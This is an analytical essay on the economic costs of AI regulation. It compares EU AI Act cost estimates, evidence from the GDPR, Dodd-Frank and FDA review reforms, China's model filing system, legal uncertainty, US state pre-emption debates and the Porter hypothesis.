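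The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank attached to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, published a far larger figure. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the Commission's study, objected that Mueller had misused its numbers. According to its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), he probably multiplied the 17% by a high forecast of all European investment in AI. The arithmetic supports this guess. The higher of the two forecasts in use at the time put that investment at about €182 billion from 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is about €31 billion.

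CEPS made two corrections, because the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems and most companies already do part of the work required for those. If 10% of AI systems are high-risk and this existing work lowers the cost by 36%, the same calculation gives about €2 billion over the five years. The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. Mueller's report classed about 35% of the economy as high-risk, although the draft regulation listed particular uses rather than whole sectors. If 35% of AI systems fell under the requirements, the total would be about €7 billion.

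Mueller's estimate for a single firm was more accurate. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he warned that a small or medium-sized business with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. CEPS replied that he had probably added the highest cost of setting up a quality system to a year's maintenance, and that only a firm without such a system would pay the full amount. But many start-ups have no such system, and CEPS accepted that these are "relevant costs" for small firms.

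Tech Monitor reported that the Center stood by its forecast after the Commission called it "flawed". The forecast covered only direct costs, and ITIF (2021) noted that it left out losses from investors avoiding European start-ups, slower use of digital technology, and entrepreneurs moving abroad. If those losses are large, the true cost could be well above €2 billion. But Mueller didn't measure them, so they don't justify his figure, which assumes that every AI system bears the cost of rules that apply to a few.

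In a newer ITIF criticism, *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) argues that American companies will bear most of the burden because they supply most of the AI that Europeans use. She gives no total for that burden. Much of her case is about fines, which can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover even when AI is a small part of its business. Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year was $281.7 billion, so its maximum fine would be nearly $20 billion, more than the $13 billion a year it expected from its entire AI business.

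However, a company can avoid the fine by obeying the law, and the 7% ceiling applies to prohibited practices such as social scoring, which ranks people by their behaviour. The possible fine is therefore a poor measure of what compliance costs a law-abiding developer. It could still make developers overcautious if the law is vague about what counts as a breach. Nagrath also argues that Chinese companies face no comparable burden because they sell so little in Europe. This is true for now, but a Chinese company that won European customers would come under the same rules. The advantage she describes comes from selling elsewhere, so Chinese companies also miss out on revenue that American companies earn in Europe.

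The 2021 dispute is of limited use for judging frontier developers' compliance costs. The original draft dealt mainly with uses of AI, and Bryan and Teodoridis note that it never mentioned large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The EU's member states and parliament added the rules for general-purpose models during negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Neither the €31 billion nor the corrected figure includes the cost of those rules.

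No one can yet compare the estimates with what companies actually spend on high-risk systems, because those requirements have not taken effect. The EU postponed them through the AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The dates below for high-risk systems come from CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, and those for the bans come from the European Commission's *AI Act*. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) describes the stage that began last summer.

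| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans take effect, including the ban on social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission begins to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and chatbots must tell users that they are AI |
| December 2026 | A ninth ban takes effect, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements begin for high-risk uses such as recruitment (originally August 2026) |
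| 2 August 2028 | Requirements begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys (originally August 2027) |

The postponement gives small firms more time to prepare, and the Omnibus also simplifies some duties for companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and moving a deadline doesn't reduce what a company will eventually have to do.

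### What other laws did to small firms

Older laws provide better evidence because researchers can compare companies before and after the laws took effect. The most relevant is the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It isn't an AI safety law, but it also requires companies to document what they do and exposes them to fines based on worldwide turnover.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store and that the arrival of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Their model of the market implied that, in the long run, people's use of apps and the benefit they get from them would also fall by about a third, even though many apps have hardly any users. An app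 that will become popular looks much like the others at release, so some of the apps that never arrived would have been successes.

App stores sell worldwide, so it is hard to find apps that the law didn't affect. Other market changes at the time could therefore explain part of the fall.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture investment in young technology firms in the EU with investment in similar firms in the United States. After GDPR took effect, the number of European deals fell by about 18% relative to American ones, and the average deal was about 40% smaller. These are short-run results, and some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply the law. If others moved their money from Europe to America, the comparison also exaggerates the worldwide loss, because it adds the American gain to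 the European loss.

Companies that survived used less data. Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, examined seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. European firms cut their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to similar American firms. These cuts are consistent with the law raising the cost of data by an average of 20%. This is a variable cost, since a firm that uses more data pays more. Production costs rose by less than 20% because data is only one of a firm's inputs.

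The GDPR also helped the largest suppliers for a time. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring visits. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

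These studies are strong evidence that a broad digital law can hurt young and small firms, but they don't show the same for every AI safety law. The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, while a law limited to frontier developers doesn't apply to an app maker with three employees. The studies also don't measure most of the privacy people gained, so they can't show that the GDPR was a mistake.

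The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the American banking law that Abiri concedes was harmful, is a similar case. Peirce, Robinson and Stratmann (2014) surveyed about 200 small banks for *How Are Small Banks Faring Under Dodd-Frank?* Roughly nine in ten said that their compliance costs had risen, and the typical bank had gone from one compliance employee to two. Banks that dislike a law have a reason to exaggerate its costs, but an extra employee is fairly easy to verify.

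One more employee is a trivial expense for a national bank, but not for a very small one. *Quantifying the Costs of Additional Regulation on Community Banks* (Feldman, Heinecke and Schmidt, 2013), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, estimates that if every bank with less than $50 million in assets had to hire two more people, another third of them would become unprofitable. If each had to add only half a position, another 6% would. These figures are calculated from the banks' accounts and are not observed failures, but they show clearly how a fixed cost can threaten a small firm.

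The number of new banks opening each year also fell after the crisis, from more than a hundred to almost none, and critics blamed regulation. Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, tested this explanation with a model of when people start banks, using data from 1976 to 2013. They concluded that at least 75% of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable. Regulation could still explain up to a quarter of the fall, so the timing alone is a poor guide to its effect.

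### The trouble with exempting small firms

If fixed costs are the problem, exempting small firms helps those that stay small but can discourage others from growing.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2021) uses records of French firms and their patent counts to study how labour regulation affects innovation. Many French labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, so a firm's costs jump when it hires its fiftieth employee. The share of firms that innovate usually rises with size, but it drops sharply just below 50 employees.

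They also looked at what happened when demand for a firm's products rose for reasons outside its control. Other firms innovated more in response, but firms just below 50 employees responded much less, presumably because a successful invention would have pushed them past the threshold. This is better evidence than the drop alone because it shows similar firms reacting differently to the same kind of opportunity.

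Using a model, the economists then estimated that across the whole country the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduced innovation by somewhat more than 5%. The losses were in incremental improvements. Firms near the threshold were about as willing as others to attempt a radical invention, since success could make crossing the threshold worthwhile.

The 5% figure can't be applied directly to AI safety rules, because they impose different burdens from labour rules. But any law with a size threshold could give companies a reason to stay below it, and the EU's decision to simplify duties for slightly larger companies moves a threshold without removing it. Legislators can weaken this incentive by phasing in duties as a company grows. The risk is smaller in laws that cover only frontier developers, because few companies are near the threshold and those well above it are competing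 too hard to shrink. A company just below it might still train a slightly smaller model to avoid the rules.

### Does regulation explain Europe's technology gap?

Opponents of AI regulation often point to Europe, which regulates digital technology more strictly than the United States and has produced far fewer leading companies. According to a Stanford University count cited by Nagrath, American developers released 40 notable AI models in 2024 and European developers released 3.

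Anu Bradford, on whose work Herbosch draws, rejects this explanation in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She argues that other differences matter more:

- **Capital markets.** European start-ups find it harder to raise large sums, because the continent's capital markets are fragmented and its venture funds are smaller.
- **Bankruptcy law.** Many European countries treat failed founders more harshly, which discourages people from taking risks.
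- **Immigration.** The United States has attracted many of the world's best engineers and founders, and Europe has done less to compete for them.
- **Labour rules.** European companies find it harder to dismiss staff when a project fails, so an ambitious project is a more expensive gamble.

The European market is also less unified than the American one, since a growing company has to deal with many languages and national laws.

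The timing supports Bradford's argument. Amazon and Google were already very large companies when the GDPR took effect in 2018, and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models did not yet apply in 2024, the year of Stanford's count. Investors may have anticipated the Act, but the Act can hardly explain a lead that took decades to build.

Bradford's argument and the GDPR studies are compatible. The studies measure how much one law changed the number of apps or deals, while she explains the size of a gap that was already there. A law could reduce venture deals by a fifth and still be a small part of why Europe has no company like Google. So her argument is a good answer to the claim that digital regulation made Europe fall behind, but it doesn't show that such regulation is harmless.

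Bradford defends digital regulation partly by blaming other kinds of regulation, such as bankruptcy law and labour rules. The French study supports her, since it found that labour rules reduce innovation. This doesn't support the claim that regulation in general has little effect on technology, but it does suggest that a European government worried about its start-ups could gain more from reforming insolvency law or finance than from abandoning AI safety rules.

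### Rules for developers and rules for users

Who has to comply matters as much as what a law requires. Alexander contrasts SB 53 with Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which was mainly meant to prevent discrimination. As passed, the Colorado law required organisations that use AI in important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to assess their systems every year, tell people about the AI and let them appeal decisions. Alexander thinks this kind of law does far more damage than SB 53 because it brings "fear and bureaucracy" to small businesses and nonprofits instead of imposing a fixed cost on companies worth trillions.

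The cost of a safety law depends partly on how many companies have to pay. Suppose one law requires ten frontier developers to spend $25 million each on testing, which they can all easily afford, and another requires 100,000 businesses to spend $5,000 each on an assessment. The second law costs $500 million in total, twice as much as the first, although each payment is 5,000 times smaller. Some of those businesses would also give up a useful AI system to avoid the assessment.

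The two kinds of law also slow different things. Rules for developers may delay the building or release of models, while rules for users mainly slow adoption. Alexander considers slower adoption more dangerous for the United States, because he expects China to compete by putting AI to use quickly rather than by building the best models. The two effects are still connected, since slow adoption reduces developers' revenue, and developers may pass their own compliance costs on to customers.

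Making developers pay also avoids duplicate testing. A developer can test a model once for all its customers. If each customer had to repeat the test, the economy would pay for the same information thousands of times. But some risks depend on how a customer uses a system. A developer can't know whether an employer will use a general-purpose model to reject applicants unfairly, so a law against that has to reach the employer in some way. Rules for developers are the cheaper way to deal with a model's dangerous abilities, but they can't replace every rule for customers.

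Alexander's picture of Colorado's law also needs correcting. The law excused businesses with fewer than 50 employees from some of its main duties, including yearly assessments, if they met conditions such as not training the system on their own data. The exemption removed much of the fixed cost for the smallest users, but it also created a threshold like the one in France.

Colorado's AI law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators meeting in August 2025 couldn't agree on how to rewrite it and postponed it to 30 June 2026. Businesses had complained about its burdens from the beginning, and Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed it. The law would have reached employers, lenders, schools and hospitals throughout the state, so many more organisations had a reason to fight it than to fight SB 53, which affects only a handful of very large developers.

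## Delay and legal uncertainty

A rule can delay a developer as well as cost it money. If a law requires a regulator's approval before release, the company must first prepare its documents and test results. Its application then sits in a queue until a reviewer is free. The reviewer examines the product and asks questions, and the company corrects whatever the reviewer objects to, which may lead to another round of review.

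These parts don't contribute equally to safety. Review and correction can find faults and remove them. Preparation sometimes does too, when a company notices a gap in its tests while writing them up. Waiting in the queue doesn't improve safety, so a regulator that shortens its queue gets products to the public sooner without making them less safe.

Queues also grow out of proportion to the number of applications. Suppose an office can review ten models a month on average, and applications arrive at random. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, each application spends an average of 1/(10 − *a*) months in the office, where *a* is the number that arrive each month. That average is half a month when eight applications arrive each month, and two months when nine and a half do. An office that looks adequately staffed can therefore cause long delays after a modest rise in applications.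 Hiring enough reviewers to handle eleven models a month would cut the two months to about 20 days.

### When a review delays a release

How much a review delays a product depends on what else the company has to finish. In project planning, the critical path is the chain of steps that sets the finishing date. Delaying a step on that path delays the whole project, while delaying any other step may not.

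Suppose a developer finishes training a model on day 0 and needs 60 more days to build the product around it. The law requires an outside review of the model, and the whole process takes 55 days: 10 for preparation, 15 in the queue, 20 for the review itself and 10 for corrections. The release date depends on how early the developer can start this process.

| Process starts | Process ends | Release | Delay | Delay if the queue is 10 days longer |
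|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 60, when the product is finished | Day 115 | Day 115 | 55 days | 65 days |
| Day 30, halfway through the product work | Day 85 | Day 85 | 25 days | 35 days |
| Day 0, when training ends | Day 55 | Day 60 | None | 5 days |

If the review starts on day *s* and takes *r* days, and the product would otherwise be ready on day *p*, the delay is *s* + *r* − *p* days, or zero if that number is negative. If a company starts the review on day 30 or day 60, the product is ready before the review ends, so every extra day in the queue delays the release by a day. If it starts on day 0, the review ends five days before the product is ready.

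Letting companies apply early might therefore reduce delay more than shortening the review would. But an early review examines an unfinished product. If the company retrains the model on day 40, the results may no longer apply, and if the law required a new review after every change, release would again have to wait for the review.

All these delays postpone the release. They slow development only if the review takes up researchers or computers that the next model needs. If a third of the research team spends ten days on corrections, the next model loses about three days of the whole team's work. A rule that required approval before training would slow development much more, because the developer could not start training the next model until the wait was over. A limit on using new models inside the company could also slow development, since developers now use their models to help build the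 next ones.

### What happened when drug reviews got faster

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve every new drug before a company can sell it, and it has kept records of its review times for decades. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which made companies pay a fee with each application. In return, the FDA agreed to review the most promising drugs within 6 months and the others within 12 months, later reduced to 10.

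The median review time fell from 26.6 months before the Act to 12.9 months over the next two decades, and to 9.9 months in the decade after another law, in 2012, made it easier for drugs to qualify for faster review (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024, *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*). It has since risen to 11.7 months for the novel drugs approved in 2024, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*.

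Abiri cites the fall from 26.6 to 9.9 months as evidence that fixed deadlines, clear expectations and enough staff can make regulation faster. This is good evidence that a slow review can be made faster. But companies needed the FDA's approval throughout, so we can't tell from the figures how review compares with no review.

Olson (2002) reports that the application fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $310,000 in 2001, and that the FDA spent most of the revenue on hiring reviewers. The staff of its drug centre grew from 1,408 in 1992 to 1,780 in 2000. By 2018 the fees covered about 80% of the salaries of staff who review new drugs, according to *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (2020).

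Olson doubts that money was the main reason for the change. Using annual figures from 1971 to 1998, she estimated that the reform reduced review times by 34–35% after allowing for the FDA's budget, staff and workload. Before 1992, reviews had tended to take longer in years with more staff. The FDA had seldom met its 180-day target, which dated from 1962, because missing it had no consequences. Under the new law, the fees would end after five years unless Congress renewed them, so the FDA risked losing the money if it missed its deadlines.

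Her estimate uses only 28 years of data, and other things changed in that period, such as pressure from AIDS activists for faster approvals. Still, it is useful evidence that extra reviewers shorten a queue only if the office uses them to work faster. The FDA apparently had little reason to do so before it faced a penalty.

The deadlines had a worrying side effect. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals piled up just before them. For a high-priority drug still under review, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth.

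They then examined the later safety record of 337 drugs that the FDA reviewed under the deadlines. If the FDA had approved a drug in the last two months before its deadline, the odds that it would later need a new black-box warning, which alerts doctors to a serious danger, were 3.27 times as high. The odds that a company would have to withdraw it for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high, but withdrawals are rare, so this figure depends on only a few drugs.

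Carpenter and colleagues think that officials under time pressure cut short the final discussions, including those about warnings and managing a drug's risks. Another possibility is that difficult drugs take longer to review and are more dangerous to begin with, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the comparison group included drugs that took even longer. The study compares drugs approved under the same system, so it doesn't show that drugs as a whole became less safe after 1992.

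It is hard to say whether the faster reviews did more good than harm. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that earlier access to drugs had benefits equivalent to saving 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

The painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004, shows how fragile that limit is. David Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States, 44% of them fatal. If each person who died lost 16 years of life, even the lower figure implies a total loss of more than 600,000 years. Nobody knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market, so it would be unfair to blame the deadlines for the whole loss, but the harm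 from one bad approval can cancel out the benefit of many quick ones.

Congress also made such mistakes harder to catch. Olson notes that the 1992 law prohibited the FDA from spending the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. A government that copied the system for AI could instead spend part of the fees on monitoring how models behave after release.

The effect on total drug development time was much smaller. According to *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals*, review times fell from more than three years to less than one between 1983 and 2017, but the time from permission to begin clinical trials to final approval stayed at about eight years. The time before review must therefore have grown from about five years to about seven. Without faster reviews the total might have reached ten years, but it was still no shorter than in 1983. This weakens Abiri's suggestion that well-designed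 procedures can reduce "overall development time", at least for drugs.

The FDA also began to accept less evidence. Between 1995–1997 and 2015–2017, the share of new drugs approved based on at least two pivotal trials (the main tests of whether a drug works) fell from 81% to 53%. Some of the extra speed may therefore have come from lower standards rather than better management.

Faster review changed where drugs appeared first. Olson reports that in the early 1980s only 2–3% of new drugs launched first in the United States, because companies usually finished other countries' review procedures first. By 1998 the figure was over 60%. American patients benefited even though the drugs took as long to develop as before. Similarly, a country that sped up its AI reviews might get new models earlier than its neighbours without changing how fast anyone builds them.

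### How long China's reviews take

China already requires a review of many AI models before release. Companies that offer generative AI to the public have to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes the system as a form of approval before market entry, because a company that doesn't meet the requirements can't launch its product. Some local governments ease the burden with subsidies, such as Shenzhen's offer of up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm a company registers.

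Abiri cites the six months for which Baidu held back ERNIE Bot to show that Chinese developers aren't free of regulation. He also argues that regulation needn't be slow, writing that most leading Chinese models cleared the process "within weeks" once companies had standard documents.

The sources he gives for "within weeks" mostly count approvals and don't report how long each one took. One reported that eleven companies had approval by 4 September 2023, less than a month after China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August. But one of those companies, Baidu, had unveiled its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in March and didn't open it to the public until 31 August. Regulators had published draft rules in April and final ones in July.

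ERNIE Bot's approval took more than five months from its unveiling, or about two weeks from the day the rules took effect. Baidu probably spent much of the five months waiting for the government to settle the procedure, so that figure is a poor guide to how long a review takes now. The two-week figure is no better, since the companies in the first group could have begun preparing months earlier.

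A better source is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, for which the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 about how the system works in practice. They said that registering an algorithm is largely a formality, but filing a large model for public use is much harder. The company has to give officials test accounts before release, and the lawyers expected officials to concentrate on whether the model produces forbidden content. The company may have to adjust the model several times until the officials are satisfied. It can't formally fail, but these rounds of adjustment can take a long time.

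AppInChina's *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?* estimates that the easier procedure takes up to 40 working days, or eight weeks. Tech Jack Solutions warns that consulting officials beforehand adds one to three months. Both are consultancies that help companies with the paperwork, so they benefit if the process sounds difficult, and neither figure covers the whole filing of a large model. But if the easier procedure can take eight weeks, filing a large model probably takes months, at least when the company needs several rounds of corrections. The evidence isn't good enough to give a typical figure.

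The public figures for 2025 and 2026 are totals of cleared services. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives the total for the end of 2024. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) and MLex (2025) give the totals for 2025, and AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* gives the total for June 2026.

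| Date | Services cleared so far | Average cleared per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 20 (during 2024) |
| End of March 2025 | 346 | 15 |
| End of June 2025 | 439 | 31 |
| End of June 2026 | 988 | 46 |

The CAC now clears more than twice as many services a month as it did in 2024, but companies may not be waiting less, because more of them may be applying. When applications arrive as fast as they are cleared, the average wait equals the number pending divided by the number cleared each month. At 46 cleared a month, 92 pending applications would mean a wait of two months, and 276 would mean six. The totals leave out pending applications, so the wait can't be calculated from them.

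The wait is also limited to products for the Chinese public. Bit Wise suggests that companies might respond by concentrating on business customers or launching abroad first. A developer that did so could earn money and learn from users while the CAC tested its model.

### The value of waiting

Uncertainty about the law can delay a project even when no regulator has to approve it. A company may do better to wait if it can't recover its investment later and will soon learn something important about the project's value. Economists call the benefit of keeping this choice open "option value".

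Suppose a company is considering a $100 million investment in an AI product, and the legislature will decide next year how to regulate it. The rule is equally likely to be light, making the product worth $180 million, or strict, making it worth $40 million. If the company waits, it will invest only under the light rule. It discounts money received a year later by dividing it by 1.1.

| Choice | Gain under the light rule | Gain under the strict rule | Expected gain |
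|---|---|---|---|
| Invest now | $80 million | −$60 million | $10 million |
| Wait a year | $73 million | $0 | $36 million |

Investing now is profitable on average, but waiting is worth $26 million more because the company avoids the possible loss. So the product arrives a year late or not at all, even though the legislature hasn't regulated anything yet.

Now suppose the legislature had already passed a moderate rule, under which the product would certainly be worth $110 million. The expected gain from investing now would still be $10 million, but the company would learn nothing useful by waiting, so it would invest immediately. A known rule can thus cause less delay than an unknown one of the same average severity. This supports the claim that clear regulation helps companies invest. A clear rule isn't always better than uncertainty, though, because a strict one would stop this investment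 altogether.

Competition reduces the value of waiting. If waiting let a rival take enough of the market to cut the product's value next year to $110 million even under the light rule, the expected gain from waiting would fall below $5 million, and the company would invest now. Frontier developers worry a lot about falling behind, so they are probably less willing to wait than a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system. If so, legal uncertainty would slow adoption more than development.

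Opponents of regulation can create uncertainty too. If one government repeals a safety law and the next is likely to restore it, companies don't know which rules will apply to a product that takes years to pay for itself. Postponing a law, as the European Union and Colorado did, also creates uncertainty when companies expect legislators to rewrite it before the new date.

Abiri cites a survey to support the claim that investors want clear rules. In it, 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth, and 52% named regulatory uncertainty as their top concern. He presents the survey among "early data from AI-specific regulation", but it is about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. Investors in those assets often didn't know which financial laws applied to what they were buying. AI companies also face uncertainty, but the survey's percentages don't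 apply to them.

### Medical devices and the first company to apply

A study of medical devices is more useful, because it measures what happens when a regulator has little experience of a product. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern compared FDA approval times for the first high-risk device of a given kind and for later ones. Approval took 34%, or 7.2 months, longer for the first devices. Stern estimated that a delay this long costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market.

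Stern found that approval times had little to do with how new a device's technology was, even though newer technology takes longer to understand. Approval times fell considerably once the FDA published objective guidelines on how it would judge a type of device. Much of the delay for pioneering devices therefore seems to come from uncertainty about what the regulator wants, and the regulator can reduce that uncertainty by writing its criteria down.

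Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers. This is consistent with their being less able to bear the extra months, but they may also avoid new markets for other reasons.

The study suggests that a licensing system for AI could delay frontier developers the most, because they regularly build systems with abilities that no regulator has assessed, and approve their imitators more quickly. That would hurt a country trying to keep a technological lead. Publishing criteria in advance should help, but AI changes faster than most medical devices, and a regulator may have to revise its guidelines so often that companies are again unsure what it requires.

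### Differing state laws

In the United States, companies also face the possibility of fifty different sets of AI rules. The case for a single federal law is that a company would have to read and follow only one set, and wouldn't need to guess which state will act next. AI products are easy to sell across state lines, so even a small developer may be subject to many states' laws as soon as it has customers in those states.

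The number of laws matters less than how compatible they are. If a company spent $200,000 to meet one state's disclosure law and $10,000 to adapt the same documents for each additional state, complying in twenty states would cost $390,000, less than twice as much as complying in one. If each state instead required separate tests costing $200,000, the total would be $4 million. If two states made contradictory demands, the company might have to sell different versions of its product or leave one of the states.

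OpenAI's count of 781 state bills is a poor measure of the burden on developers. Many bills never become law, and many of those that do are unrelated to each other. A frontier developer can often follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, which takes little more work than following them in that state alone.

Good evidence on the actual cost of differing AI laws is scarce. The best-known figures on differing state laws concern privacy. In *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022), ITIF estimated that if all fifty states passed their own privacy laws, businesses would pay more than $1 trillion over ten years to comply with other states' laws. This is a forecast from an organisation that wanted Congress to override the states. Like the GDPR, these laws would reach far more businesses than a law that covers only AI developers. NetChoice's report that start-ups were putting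 off AI plans is more relevant, but it is an anecdote from a trade association.

Congress could remove the differences by passing a federal law that overrides state laws, which is called pre-emption. By late 2026 it hadn't done so. The Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium in 2025, and that December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, published in October 2026, describes Colorado's law as the test case.

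An executive order can't repeal a state's law, so its effect depends largely on the courts. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has opposed every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025 and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. In the meantime, companies have to prepare for laws that a court may strike down, and that uncertainty makes waiting attractive.

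The most serious attempt at a compromise came in June 2026, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill in the House of Representatives. It would override state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

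Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Democrats then made gains in the November elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differences between states to continue, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.

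The draft shows how hard it is to reduce delay and uncertainty together. Audits twice a year needn't delay any particular release. But overriding only the state laws on development would mainly help the companies best able to afford compliance. An employer or lender using AI in several states could still face different rules in each. Three years is also a short time for a company planning a data centre or a new line of products. The company would know which state laws it could ignore at first, but not which ones might apply by the time the investment paid off.

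## Whether regulation can cause innovation

A rule that takes a company time and money to follow may also push it to invent something useful. If the invention saves enough, the company could end up better off than without the rule. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis, after Michael Porter of Harvard Business School, who proposed it for environmental regulation in 1991. Porter and van der Linde (1995) set out the full argument in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, claiming that properly designed standards can trigger innovation that may "partially or more than fully offset" the cost of complying.

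*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) divides the hypothesis into three versions, following a 1997 paper by the economists Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer. In the weak version, regulation prompts innovation of some kind. In the narrow version, flexible rules, such as a tax on each tonne of pollution, prompt more innovation than rules that prescribe a technology. In the strong version, the innovation often saves or earns a company more than compliance costs.

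Only the strong version would mean that a rule costs companies nothing overall. The weak version can be true even of a ruinous rule, because a company facing a huge expense has a strong reason to look for ways to reduce it. Abiri calls environmental regulation "perhaps the strongest counterevidence" to the idea that countries must give up safety for speed. He relies on the strong version, taking the Porter hypothesis to mean that innovation more than repays the cost of complying. Porter and van der Linde were more careful, and admitted that innovation can't always cover the whole cost, especially in the short term.

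### From a rule to a saving

Porter and van der Linde regard pollution as a sign of waste. A factory has already paid for the solvent that evaporates from its vats, and it may pay again to clean up the fumes. Its managers may not know how much they are losing, because nobody has measured it. A rule can expose the loss by making them measure it. A 1986 American law led more than 20,000 factories to report their releases of some 320 toxic chemicals. Porter and van der Linde note that collecting such information often leads companies to pollute less, even when no law requires them to.

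The rule also gives engineers a reason to work on the problem and makes that work a safer investment. A company that develops a cleaner process can expect other factories to need one, and its competitors can't undercut it by continuing to pollute. The work may lead to cheaper production, a better product or new equipment to sell. Scandinavian paper makers adopted cleaner processes early, and their suppliers Kamyr and Sunds went on to sell bleaching equipment abroad. Early adoption brings this advantage only if other countries move towards similar rules. American skill in cleaning up abandoned toxic sites has little export value if no other country requires such clean-ups.

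Some of the savings were large. When regulators made Dow Chemical close the ponds where it evaporated wastewater, Dow spent $250,000 redesigning the process and saved $2.4 million a year.

Other cases look less impressive when compared with having no rule. A 3M plant that coated tablets spent $60,000 on replacing its solvent with water, which avoided the need for $180,000 of pollution-control equipment and saved $15,000 a year on solvent. But without a rule, 3M would not have needed the equipment, so only the solvent saving counts, and that took four years to cover the $60,000.

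Porter and van der Linde also cite a broader study of 29 chemical plants, which identified 181 efforts to produce less waste. Only one of these efforts raised a plant's costs overall. However, the companies had chosen these projects, and companies tend to avoid projects that lose money. The companies also named the cost of waste disposal as a motive more often than regulation, although regulation had probably helped make disposal expensive.

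### When the savings repay the cost

In this invented example, a factory spends $500,000 a year to comply with a rule. In the first year, its engineers spend another $300,000 redesigning the production process. The new process saves $300,000 in materials in the second year and $700,000 in every later year.

| Year | Spending | Savings | Result for the year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800,000 | $0 | −$800,000 | −$800,000 |
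| 2 | $500,000 | $300,000 | −$200,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $700,000 | +$200,000 | −$800,000 |
| 5 | $500,000 | $700,000 | +$200,000 | −$400,000 |
| 7 | $500,000 | $700,000 | +$200,000 | $0 |
| 8 | $500,000 | $700,000 | +$200,000 | +$200,000 |

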